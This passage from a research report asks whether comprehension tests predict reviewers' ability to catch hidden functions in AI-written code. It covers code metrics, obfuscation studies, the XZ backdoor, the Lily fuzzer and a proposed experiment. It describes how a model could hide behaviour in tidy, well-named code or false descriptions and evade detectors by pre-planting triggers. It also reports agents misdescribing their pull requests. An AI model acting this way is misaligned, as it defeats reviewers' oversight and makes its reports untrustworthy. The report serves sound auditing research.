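The programs that got past the ten reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiment were dense, with many branches and few helper functions, but they came from one small model with an unusual reward. How far the obfuscation experiments apply to AI-written code in general depends on how often that code has the features that slowed or misled readers. Researchers have compared AI-written and human-written code on many of these features, but they measured the code and not people reading it, so predictions about time, accuracy or confidence have to come from the earlier experiments.

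### Length and volume

The largest paired comparison suggests that models write less code than people do. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions from public repositories and had three models each write a version of every function from its description. The table gives averages per function.

| | Python, human | Python, models | Java, human | Java, models | C, human | C, models |
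|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 12.8 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Deepest nesting | 1.25 | 0.86 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

Improta and colleagues think the models' functions are short because they leave out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. That is plausible, since a model given only a description has much less information about the surrounding program than the original author had. The models are also old (GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and gpt-oss-20B) and were limited to 512 tokens per function. The newest, gpt-oss-20B, wrote longer functions than GPT-3.5-turbo from some of the same descriptions.

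Agents that change existing projects write at least as much code as people. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' solutions were consistently longer than the reference solutions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. But *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no difference in 3,858 pull requests (changes proposed to a project for review), where agents added 23.8 lines on average and people 23.0. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports small differences in the number of changed lines, but it uses the same public collection of pull requests, so it adds little independent evidence.

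The amount of code also depends on what people ask for. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes a student project with a target of 100,000 lines. A student asked an agent how to reach it, and the agent wrote a script that generated seven files of 3,999 functions each. The application used none of these nearly 28,000 functions. The target created the incentive to add code, and the agent let the student do so with almost no effort.

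Layering is the obfuscation technique most similar to simply adding more code. Students fixed fewer bugs in the longer, layered C programs, but the lines that opaque predicates added to the Java programs did little harm. Extra code should therefore matter mainly when reviewers have to read it, slowing them down and causing misses once they run out of time. An auditor can skip less of it than someone fixing a known bug. It is fairly safe to predict that extra code will increase review time and reduce accuracy, but not by how much. Reviewers who know they have skimmed should also feel less confident, though none of the experiments on code size measured confidence.

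### Few functions and many branches

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 15 coding agents built small programs in several stages, each time extending their own earlier code. To measure how far a program's complexity sits in a few large functions, the researchers gave every function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

They then calculated the share of a program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 3. The large function weighs 20 × √100 = 200 and each small one weighs 3 × √16 = 12, so the share is 200 / 320, or about 63%.

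The average was 68% for the agents and 34% for 473 public Python repositories. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. It wrote seven nearly identical pairs of branches for seven command-line options instead of one helper function for all of them.

The gap probably overstates how much harder the agents' code is to follow. The agents wrote small tools from scratch, whereas the repositories include major frameworks. The share also depends on the cut-off at 10. Splitting the 100-line function above into four functions with a complexity of about 6 would reduce the share to zero, but a reader would have just as many decisions to follow. Agents can also write differently when told to. A prompt that listed bloated patterns to avoid reduced GPT-5.5's share from 49% to 21%, well below the repositories' average, but it also reduced the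 share of stages at which the model's program passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Other comparisons disagree about branching. Among the functions that Improta and colleagues collected, those written by models were less complex, but mostly because they were shorter. Subtracting one from a function's cyclomatic complexity gives its number of decisions. By that count, human Python has about 24 decisions per 100 lines and the models' Python has about 22. The figures are 19 and 16 in Java, and 19 and 20 in C. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) reports that human solutions were longer but generally less complex than those of five OpenAI models, including GPT-5.1, on programming challenges that the models solved correctly.

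*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any difference in complexity or nesting between AI-written and human-written code in real projects. It identified AI-written code by searching for comments in which developers credited an AI tool. It then matched 36,855 functions and similar units with human-written code from the same projects, dating from before the first sign of AI use. It also matched the samples by length, so it could not find a difference in function length. Developers had chosen the AI-written code and may have edited it, so it resembles what ends up in a project more than what a reviewer first receives.

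Writing everything in one long function resembles inlining, in which an obfuscator replaces a function call with the function's own code. None of the experiments tested inlining alone. Reviewers missed more faults after Wen and colleagues' model stopped using helper functions, but its programs had also become better at passing simple tests.

Heavy branching resembles control-flow flattening in that both raise cyclomatic complexity. However, flattening also scrambles the order of the code, while a reader can follow a long chain of conditions from top to bottom, so the flattening experiments probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary branching. Large, branching functions should take longer to read and leave reviewers less sure, but the evidence that they cause reviewers to miss more defects is weak. Reviewers at Chromium OS did not miss more security defects in more complex files.

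### Duplicated and unused code

Orlanski and colleagues also counted redundant lines, which duplicated other code or matched one of 137 wasteful patterns. These made up 44% of the agents' code and 19% of the repositories'. The researchers based some of the patterns on waste they had seen in agents' code, which biases the count against the agents. Still, only 18 of the 473 repositories had a higher share of redundant lines than the agents' average.

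Mao and colleagues found that in real projects, duplicated lines made up 27.6% of human-written code but 14.3% of AI-written code. Most of the difference came from copies in separate files.

One way to reconcile the results, according to Huang and colleagues, is that people copy and paste code, which text-matching tools can detect, while agents duplicate existing functions in different words. To catch such duplicates, the researchers used a model that scores how similar two functions are in meaning. They compared each new function with the project's existing ones and kept the highest score in each pull request. In the one project they analysed this way, with 617 pull requests, these scores averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Part of that gap may arise because only the highest score counts, so a pull request that adds more functions has more chances to score high.

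The evidence on unused code is just as mixed. Improta and colleagues found about 6 unused parameters per 100 C functions in human code, 8 in gpt-oss-20B's, 19 in Qwen2.5-Coder's and 31 in DeepSeek-Coder's. The prompts included the original function's heading, so a model that implemented only part of the function's behaviour would leave some parameters unused. Many of the unused parameters may therefore indicate missing functionality rather than hidden functionality.

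In the real projects, warnings about dead code and unused values were more common in human code, at roughly 7 per 1,000 lines, compared with 4.5 in AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports about 52,600 warnings for unused variables, parameters and arguments in 302,579 AI-written commits (saved sets of changes), or about one for every six commits, but gives no human figure for comparison.

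The obfuscation most similar to unused code is dead code behind opaque predicates, which made students slower at changing the Java programs but no less accurate. Ordinary unused code should be easier to deal with, because a standard tool can report that nothing calls a function, whereas opaque predicates are designed to defeat such tools. But an auditor, unlike the students, can't safely ignore a branch just because it never runs during testing.

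A reviewer who has understood one copy of duplicated code will probably skim the next, and could miss a small difference between them and still feel just as confident. This is a guess, because the obfuscation experiments did not test it.

### Unfamiliar idioms

A programming idiom is a customary way of writing something, such as a loop that counts up from zero. Nguyen and colleagues' JavaScript obfuscator made code less idiomatic by disguising simple operations and numbers, and students' accuracy fell.

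Typical model output seems to be more predictable than human code. Improta and colleagues trained simple statistical predictors on part of the code from each author, human or model, and tested how well they guessed the next symbol in the rest. With names and values replaced by placeholders, human code was the hardest to predict in all three languages. In Python, it took about 0.95 bits per symbol, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the models' code (fewer bits mean more predictable code). This shows that the models' code is repetitive, which is not quite the same as being what a human reader expects. But predictors trained on human code also did much better on the models' code than predictors trained on the models' code did on human code.

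If predictable code is easier to follow, AI-written code should take less time to read and leave reviewers more confident. The evidence linking predictability to understanding is indirect, and comes mainly from the finding that programmers showed signs of confusion at points in the code to which a language model assigned low probability. Familiarity also depends on the reader, since a developer new to a language will find many of its ordinary idioms strange.

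### Names, comments and descriptions

Model-written names tend to be long and conventional. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compared repositories that had signs of language-model use with repositories that didn't. Names in the first group were longer, averaging 16.5 characters against 12.7 in Rust and 14.5 against 11.8 in Java, and they followed each language's usual style more closely. The two groups may have differed in other ways. Style also varies between models. According to *Code Fingerprints* (2026), Claude tended to use longer names in Java, while ChatGPT more often used shorter ones and wrote the fewest comments.

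Mao and colleagues found more comments in AI-written files than in human-written ones. Their search method may have contributed to this, because it could only find code with a comment crediting an AI tool.

A long name or a detailed comment can still be wrong, and these studies did not check whether names and comments were accurate. The nearest evidence is on the descriptions that agents write for their pull requests. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, flagged 406 of 23,247 descriptions (1.7%) as a poor match for the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Of the 432 full or partial mismatches they sorted by hand, 45% claimed changes that the agent had not made, and 22% left out significant changes, the only kind of mismatch that resembles hidden functionality.

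The true rate of misleading descriptions could be considerably higher than 1.7%. The automatic score relied on clues such as whether a description was long enough for the size of the change and mentioned the right file types. A fluent description that omits one behaviour could easily pass. In a test sample, the score caught only 55% of the mismatches that human annotators found.

Reviewers accepted 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the others, and the accepted flagged ones took longer to merge (56 hours versus 16). These figures don't show that reviewers usually notice a false description. More than half of the flagged pull requests came from Copilot, whose mismatches were mostly changes it claimed but had not made, which are easy to spot. An omission that nobody noticed would not cause a rejection or a delay.

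Code that is described wrongly resembles code with misleading names. Random misleading names did little measurable harm to students' accuracy, but plausible ones led some professional developers to quick, wrong answers, and DIRTY's misplaced labels also misled many readers. This is reasonable evidence that a plausible false name lowers accuracy without causing a delay that would warn of the problem, although it comes from few people and a handful of functions. The evidence on confidence is thinner, and applying any of these findings to comments and descriptions is an extrapolation.

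### Code that is hard to read and code that is easy to misread

Two programming contests show how different these problems can be. The International Obfuscated C Code Contest, which began in 1984, rewards creatively obscure programs. Readers of a winning entry can usually tell immediately that they do not understand it.

Scott Craver of Binghamton University founded the Underhanded C Contest in 2005, and it last ran in 2015. Entrants had to write a program that performed both an ordinary task and a malicious behaviour described in the rules. The program had to pass a rigorous inspection and, if somebody found the problem, look like an honest mistake. Success depended on readers believing that they had understood the code. The contest shows that people can write such programs, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary reviewer would miss the malicious part, because the judges knew that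 every entry had one.

Code that is hard to read should lengthen reviews and lower confidence, which gives a reviewer some warning that more work is needed. When code has an inaccurate description, review time and confidence can look normal while accuracy falls. The table applies this distinction to each feature.

| Feature | Closest obfuscation | Time | Accuracy | Confidence | Strength of the inference |
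|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheer volume | Layering | Longer, up to the limit | Lower if the extra code needs reading | Probably lower | Moderate for time and accuracy |
| Few functions | Inlining | Probably longer | Possibly lower | Probably lower | Weak, never tested alone |
| Heavy branching | Control-flow flattening | Longer | Possibly lower | Probably lower | Weak, since flattening also scrambles the order |
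| Redundant or unused code | Dead code behind opaque predicates | Somewhat longer | Little change, except where near-copies differ | Unknown | Moderate for time, weak for accuracy |
| Unfamiliar idioms | Disguised operations and numbers | Longer | Lower | Probably lower | Weak, and typical model output is conventional |
| False names, comments or descriptions | Misleading renaming | Normal or shorter | Lower | Normal or higher | Moderate for names, weak for the rest |

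Developers who receive more agent-written code than they can read often skim its summaries and function headings, which are the parts that are wrong in a misdescribed program. They may therefore approve a large change quickly and confidently, although the table predicts slow and hesitant approval for volume alone.

Huang and colleagues found no sign that agents' redundant code bothered reviewers. Comments on agents' pull requests contained less anger and disgust than comments on people's. The researchers suggest that reviewers are less careful because the code looks plausible. But they measured emotion across many projects and redundancy in only one, and reviewers may express less anger because they see little point in directing it at a program.

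### Why model-written code may be easier to audit

Much of this evidence suggests that typical model-written code is no harder to audit than human code, and perhaps easier. It is structurally predictable and has long, conventional names. In real projects it differs little from human code in structure and contains fewer copied lines. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* reports that agents' descriptions match their changes slightly better than people's do. A company can also ask a model for simpler code, as the experiment with GPT-5.5 showed, which is harder to ask of a colleague who has left.

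Accurate, descriptive names can speed up an auditor's reading, as Avidan and Feitelson found. Specific names also let the auditor check a function's behavior against its name. If a function called `save_report_to_disk` opens a network connection, something is wrong, but if the function were called `f`, the auditor would have no stated purpose to compare with its behavior. A clumsy addition also stands out when the rest of the program follows one style.

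These advantages are greatest when the model has not hidden anything in the code. Accurate names and regular structure should make unintentional mistakes easier to find, and most of a reviewer's work is looking for those. A model that hid functionality in the code would presumably name and format it as neatly as the rest. The reviewer would have to notice that a tidy, well-named function does slightly more than its name indicates, and the tidiness would give them little reason to check.

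## Which measures carry over to auditing

A reviewer of tidy code with clear names still has to decide where to read, whether an oddity matters and when to stop. In most of the comprehension experiments, participants had these decisions made for them. The table compares those experiments with ones in which people had to find a problem or judge a whole program.

| Study | Readers | Code | Task | Told what to look for? | Time allowed | What moved |
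|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakdan and colleagues | 21 students, 9 malware analysts | Six decompiled functions | Answer questions about a function | Yes | About 3 hours planned for students, 2 for analysts | Accuracy strongly, confidence less, time unclear |
| Ceccato and colleagues | 74 students | Two Java programs of just over 1,000 lines | Explain and change named features | Yes | 2 hours for four tasks | With renaming, time to understand and success at changes |
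| Regano and colleagues | 152 students | Three C programs, 255 to 1,024 lines once obfuscated | Fix a visible bug | Yes, a symptom | 70 minutes | Success, hardly time |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 students | 20 functions of under 15 lines | Predict an output | Yes | 75 minutes for 12 questions | Time, and accuracy in JavaScript |
| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices, 24 experts | Two decompiled programs of about 450 lines | Explain how to reach a protected file | Yes, a goal | Own pace | With a model's help, novices' points per minute |
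| Braz and colleagues (2021) | 146 developers | A Java change of about 140 lines | Review the change | Not at first | Own pace | Detection, after a warning |
| Lit and colleagues | 36 people | 12 running programs | Judge whether each is malicious | Yes, but not how many | Under 5 minutes suggested | Sensitivity, in the second session |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 students | Model-written answers to 250 puzzles | Judge whether each is correct | Yes, any error | 10 minutes | Misses, hardly time |

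Only the last two experiments included sound programs, so the others could not measure a false-alarm rate. None of the eight experiments varied only how obscure the code was while people searched for behaviour that might not be there, so any claim that the measures carry over to audits is an inference.

### The part of an audit that a comprehension test covers

Suppose a reviewer can catch a hidden function only by reading it, understanding it and objecting to it. Then

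P(catch) = P(read) × P(understand, once read) × P(object, once understood)

Comprehension accuracy estimates how often a reviewer understands the code they read, which is one of three steps in catching a hidden function. Suppose a reviewer reads the relevant passage 50% of the time, understands it in 80% of those cases, and objects in 60% of the cases they understand. They will catch 24% of hidden functions. Obfuscation that halves understanding would halve that rate to 12%, but perfect understanding would raise it only to 30%, because most of this reviewer's misses come from not reading the passage or not objecting to it.

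A reviewer is less likely to read the flawed code when the program is large. Someone asked to explain a given passage doesn't have to find it first, and the experts in Mantovani and colleagues' study, who knew their goal, never looked at many of the blocks in front of them. How much a reviewer reads also depends on whether they know there is something to find. A student with a broken quiz program keeps looking because the program still doesn't work, while an auditor who has found nothing after an hour may reasonably conclude that the program is clean. Whether a reviewer notices a flaw in code they have read depends on what they have in mind, since a warning about security helped some developers find a flaw in code they had already read.

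Tools can change an auditor's time, accuracy and confidence. Nguyen et al. and Doria et al. did not let participants run the code, which makes sense in a study of reading. But an auditor can search the whole project, run it, record its network traffic and compare it with an earlier version. Obscure code hampers some of these methods much more than others.

An obfuscation tool doesn't tailor its output to the question the experimenter will ask, but an author hiding a function may know that reviewers start with the files that handle passwords, and put it elsewhere. A miss rate measured against one author can therefore be too low for another, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained their model on the kind of test that reviewers run.

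### Time as a cost and as a warning

Reading time probably carries over to auditing as a measure of effort. Renaming more than doubled the time students needed to understand parts of the Java programs, and every kind of obfuscation added about a minute to the time needed to predict an output. An auditor who has to explain a suspicious function does similar work and would presumably slow down for similar reasons. A company that wants a written explanation of every function that contacts the network could time a few reviewers on its own code and use those times to plan the audit.

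Time is much weaker evidence of whether an audit worked. In a comprehension experiment, timing ends when the participant answers correctly. An auditor reading a clean program has nothing to find and must decide when to stop, so the recorded time depends partly on the auditor's patience and workload.

Even when there is an answer to find, slower reading can go with higher or lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy on Python functions with meaningless names fell from 78% to 30% as answers became slower. On Python functions with flattened control flow, accuracy rose from 20% among the fastest answers to 64% among slower ones, then dropped to 33% among the slowest. Each figure is based on only about a dozen answers, so the pattern is only suggestive. Code with a false description may not slow readers down.

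### From 39 minutes to 2,300 hours

Published reading times invite multiplication. Votipka and colleagues cite an average of 39 minutes for malware snippets of less than 150 lines, a figure that very likely comes from students' successful attempts with one decompiler. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives the size of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, as 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig, excluding comments, before a model translated it into Rust. Reading all of it at the students' pace would take

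535,000 / 150 × 39 minutes ≈ 139,000 minutes ≈ 2,300 hours

or more than a year of full-time work for one person.

The listings averaged about 75 lines, not 150, which doubles the estimate to 4,600 hours. The time per line also varied widely. Successful students took 57 minutes on a 39-line decryption function and 44 minutes on a 148-line address generator. At the first rate, Bun would take about 13,000 hours, and at the second, about 2,700.

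Reading a large program also differs from reading separate snippets. A reader who has learned how a project handles errors needn't learn it again in the next file, so later files should go faster. But an author can split a hidden function between files, and Bun had 1,448 Zig files, which make just over a million pairs. Few of those pairs will interact in ways that matter, but reviewers have to find the ones that do. The students also worked from decompiled code, whereas Bun's reviewers would have the original source.

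More importantly, the 2,300 hours of reading would not amount to an audit. Only 11 of the students' 42 attempts with that decompiler succeeded. At that rate, the reader would understand about 930 of Bun's roughly 3,600 stretches of 150 lines. Even a reader who understood every stretch might not object to the right one.

Sumner's team checked the translation without reading all of it. Over 11 days, instances of the model Claude added more than a million lines, at a peak of about 1,300 lines a minute. At the students' pace, reading one minute of that peak output would take over five and a half hours. Two other instances reviewed each piece of code, instructed to look for reasons it was wrong, and a test suite with a million assertions checked the program's behaviour. Sumner monitored the process by reading its output and, when something went wrong, had Claude change the process instead of patching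 the code by hand.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and has an interest in the result, but the examples of bugs that the reviewing instances caught are specific. In one, the code compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice. The examples are evidence that the process can find mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it can find hidden functions, because tests may never trigger one and a reviewer that is the same model as the author may share its blind spots. Reviewers can at least compare a translation with the old file, which lacks any added behaviour, but they have no old file to compare with when a program is written from scratch.

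### Accuracy when tampering is rare

A reader who cannot say what a function does will struggle to explain why it should not be there. That is a strong reason to use comprehension accuracy to measure how hard the last stage of an audit is, after a search, a tool or a colleague has picked out a few suspicious lines. Accuracy also showed difficulty that time taken did not, in both the layered C programs and the model-written puzzle solutions.

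The case for using comprehension measures to judge how hard it is to find flaws is much weaker, because reviewers can miss a flaw in code they understand, as many did with the vacation bookings. Comprehension scores also leave out false alarms, which matter a great deal when few files are bad.

Suppose a reviewer flags 30% of tampered files and 10% of clean ones. The sensitivity index is

d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.10) ≈ −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76

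This is a modest but real ability to tell tampered files from untampered ones. In an experiment where half the files were tampered with, three out of four of the reviewer's flags would be right. If the same reviewer instead checked 1,000 files, five of them tampered with, the average result would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Clean | 99.5 | 895.5 | 995 |

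About 1.5% of the 101 flags are correct. If each flag takes half an hour to check, the company spends about 50 hours to find one or two tampered files and still misses three or four.

The reviewer's approvals are also weak evidence that a file wasn't tampered with. An approval lowers the chance of tampering only from 0.5% to about 0.39%. The reviewer gave the right verdict on almost 90% of the files, but approving every file unread would score 99.5%, so the share of correct verdicts is a useless measure here.

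More caution about raising the alarm would not solve the problem. With the same d′ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the reviewer would be right in about 3% of flags but would catch only about 6% of the tampered files. To do better, the reviewer has to become better at distinguishing the files. (The example assumes that the rates stay the same when tampering is rare, although reviewers would probably grow less suspicious.)

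### Confidence in what one has read and in what is absent

Confidence is very easy to collect and can help a second reviewer decide where to look. It rose with performance in the malware experiment, and Wen and colleagues' reviewers had some doubt about most of the additional faulty programs they approved.

A reader who explains a function claims to understand code they have seen, and a question or two can test that claim. But an auditor who approves a program claims that it does nothing else, even in code the auditor skimmed or never opened. Code that is easy to follow will probably make people more confident in both claims, although it supports only the first. Readers' sense of their own effort is also unreliable, since students who used a chatbot worked measurably harder without reporting a heavier workload.

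To be useful, the ratings have to be higher for tampered files than for clean ones, as well as calibrated. In the example with 1,000 files, a reviewer who gave every file a 0.5% chance of being tampered with would be perfectly calibrated, but no one could use those ratings to decide which files to inspect.

Comparing confidence with known answers first can make it more useful. Doria and colleagues did this with the model that marked their analysts' reports. They adjusted the model's stated confidence using reports that experts had already marked, then tested the adjusted confidence on other reports. When it was above 0.93, about 96% of the points the model awarded were correct.

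A company could plant faults and check its reviewers in the same way, but it would need many more verdicts than most reviewers produce. A reviewer who is 95% confident in each of twenty verdicts should make one error on average. Someone who is right only 85% of the time would still have about a one-in-six chance of making no more than one error in twenty.

### How half a second exposed the XZ backdoor

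Some of the best-known discoveries of hidden functions did not start with a reviewer reading and understanding the code, although the formula for catching a hidden function assumed that the reviewer has to do both. In early 2024, the software developer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on test installations of Debian Linux were using a lot of processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) traced these symptoms to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used data compression package. A backdoor is a hidden function that gives access or privileges to anyone who knows its secret trigger. A failed login took 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it.

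Freund recorded which instructions the computer executed with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two recordings diverged. This led him to code that had taken over a function used to check login keys. Freund, who was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, had not yet worked out exactly what that code checked for, but he had enough evidence to warn everyone to upgrade.

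Careful reading of the project's source code would probably not have been enough to find the attack. A line that set it in motion was in the packaged releases but not in the public repository, so even a reviewer with a perfect comprehension score on every source file in the repository would have missed it. Most of the malicious code was disguised inside compressed files supposedly meant for testing, though the tests in version 5.6.0 did not use them. An alert reviewer might have asked what those files were for.

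The backdoor's author had also tried to make it hard to investigate. The malicious code installed itself only during builds of certain Linux packages, and it stayed inactive when it detected some debugging tools. Freund at first could not reproduce the delay when he started the login server by hand. After the backdoor caused memory errors, the next release included changes to hide them.

This catch was lucky, so it is weak evidence of how often watching a program's behaviour reveals a backdoor. The delay came from one slow step in which the backdoor searched tables in memory, and a more efficient version might have gone unnoticed. Backdoors that cause no symptoms are also less likely to become known.

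### What Lily finds by running the program

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) introduces Lily, a tool that searches systematically for odd behaviour. It uses fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. During each run, Lily records the kinds of system calls the program makes, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file, start another program or use the network.

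Lily raises an alarm if an input makes the new version produce a combination of system calls that it does not produce on ordinary inputs saved from earlier fuzzing, and that the previous version does not produce on the same input. Lily then picks out the changed lines involved.

For example, a real backdoor in the file server vsFTPd gave full control of the machine to anyone who logged in with a username containing ":)". The fuzzer eventually generates such a name, and the program responds by opening a network connection and starting a command shell, a combination that ordinary logins never produce. The compromised release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily narrowed these down to seven lines in one file.

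Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 backdoors, three of them from real attacks. They ran it 20 times on each backdoored commit, for ten minutes per run, and it raised an alarm in 233 of the 260 runs (90%). On 432 harmless commits, it raised an alarm in 17 of 8,640 runs (0.2%). For whole releases, the detection rate was 83% and the false-alarm rate was 4.3%. Using only one of Lily's two tests, whichever it was, raised the false-alarm rate for commits to at least 10%.

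If five in 1,000 commits were backdoored, about 70% of alarms would be correct at these rates, compared with 1.5% for the reviewer in the earlier example. Real backdoors are much rarer. At one in 100,000 commits, only about one alarm in 220 would be correct, though each alarm would come with a short list of lines and an input that triggers the behaviour.

The 90% is not an estimate of the share of all hidden functions that Lily would catch. Ten of the backdoors were synthetic and came from a collection the same researchers had created to test such tools. Fuzzing covered only about 32% of the lines on average in a sample of changes from these projects. It also has trouble getting past a cryptographic check like the one in the XZ backdoor, and XZ is not among the three attacks that Kokkonis and colleagues think Lily would have stopped. Lily does not check where data goes, so if a spreadsheet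 converter already uploads files, sending a second copy to another server might not produce a new combination of calls.

An author who knows about Lily could try to evade it by first adding the secret trigger in a harmless commit, so that inputs that activate it enter the collection of ordinary ones. In a simulation of an extreme version of this, adding 100 such inputs reduced detection to 54%. A stricter mode brought detection back to 90% but raised the false alarm rate to about 2.5%. A coding agent that contributes to a project every day would have many chances to plant a trigger this way. Lily also can't check a completely new program, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

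Lily's results still show that code can be hard to read without being hard to audit. Renaming every variable in a program leaves its system calls unchanged, and so does flattening, unless it also keeps the fuzzer from reaching the relevant code. A change that doubled a person's reading time might therefore have no effect on the tool's results.

People still have to judge the alarms, so the comprehension experiments are relevant again here. Lily's reports averaged no more than 12 lines per program, and the maintainer knows those lines are suspicious. Judging them is much closer to explaining a malware function than to searching a project. Kokkonis and colleagues checked the reports themselves and did not test how quickly or accurately maintainers could interpret them, so it would be useful to measure maintainers' reading times and accuracy.

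### An experiment that would test the link

To test whether comprehension predicts detection, researchers could give the same reviewers both kinds of task. A model would write small programs from detailed descriptions, and the researchers would make four versions of each: clear and clean, clear and tampered, obscured and clean, and obscured and tampered. Obscuring a program would leave its behaviour unchanged. Each tampered version would do something that its description omits. Each clean version would have a harmless addition of similar size that its description mentions, so that reviewers couldn't learn to suspect the longer program. The researchers would also have to remove accidental clues, such as a helper function that nothing calls.

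Each reviewer would see only one version of any program. For some programs, reviewers would answer questions about marked passages. For others, they would get the whole program and decide whether it did anything that its description left out. The two tasks have to use different programs, because a question about a passage would draw attention to it. Half of the reviewers would start with each task. After all the verdicts were in, the researchers could show reviewers the hidden functions they had missed and ask what the code did. A correct answer would suggest that the reviewer could understand the function but had overlooked it or seen no reason to object.

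Reviewers would mark any suspicious lines in each program and give a probability that the program had been tampered with. The software would record which files they opened and when they first marked a line. The time of the first mark matters because *Junk code* reports that people mostly spot malicious junk code early, so the total review time might not show when they found it.

Payment should reward honest probabilities, which Wen and colleagues' scheme did not. One option is to deduct (1 − p)² if the program was tampered with and p² if it was clean. For a reviewer who believes that the chance is q, the expected deduction is

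q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

The analysis has to keep differences between people apart from differences between programs. Good programmers may do well at both tasks, which would produce a correlation even if obscure code were no harder to audit. The proxy needs something more specific, namely that reviewers detect less in programs that people find harder to understand. A simple model of this is

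P(flag) = Φ(a + bC + T(d + eC))

Here Φ is the inverse of z and converts a z-score back into a proportion. C is other readers' average comprehension score on the same version of the program, and T is 1 if the program was tampered with and 0 if it was clean. The reviewers' sensitivity d′ is d + eC, so e should be positive if the proxy works. A full analysis would add terms for each reviewer and program. It would also test whether comprehension scores predict detection in new programs better than a plain line count, because otherwise the comprehension tests would not be worth running.

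Such an experiment would take a lot of reviewers' time. Wen and colleagues found that the share of incorrect programs that reviewers rejected fell from about 70% to 52%. Researchers would need about 110 verdicts on clear tampered programs and 110 on obscured ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, even if all the verdicts were independent. If a quarter of the programs were tampered with, that would mean almost 900 audits. Sixty reviewers would have to do about 15 each, which would take each of them more than seven hours at half an hour per program, not counting any comprehension tasks.

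With more money, the researchers could let half of the reviewers run the programs, and make tampering much rarer for one group to see whether its hit rate drops. They should also include some clear programs with a plausible but false comment beside the hidden function. If reviewers answered questions about the rest of the code in those programs quickly, correctly and confidently, but still approved the programs, then time, accuracy and confidence would all have failed on the code where auditors most need a warning.
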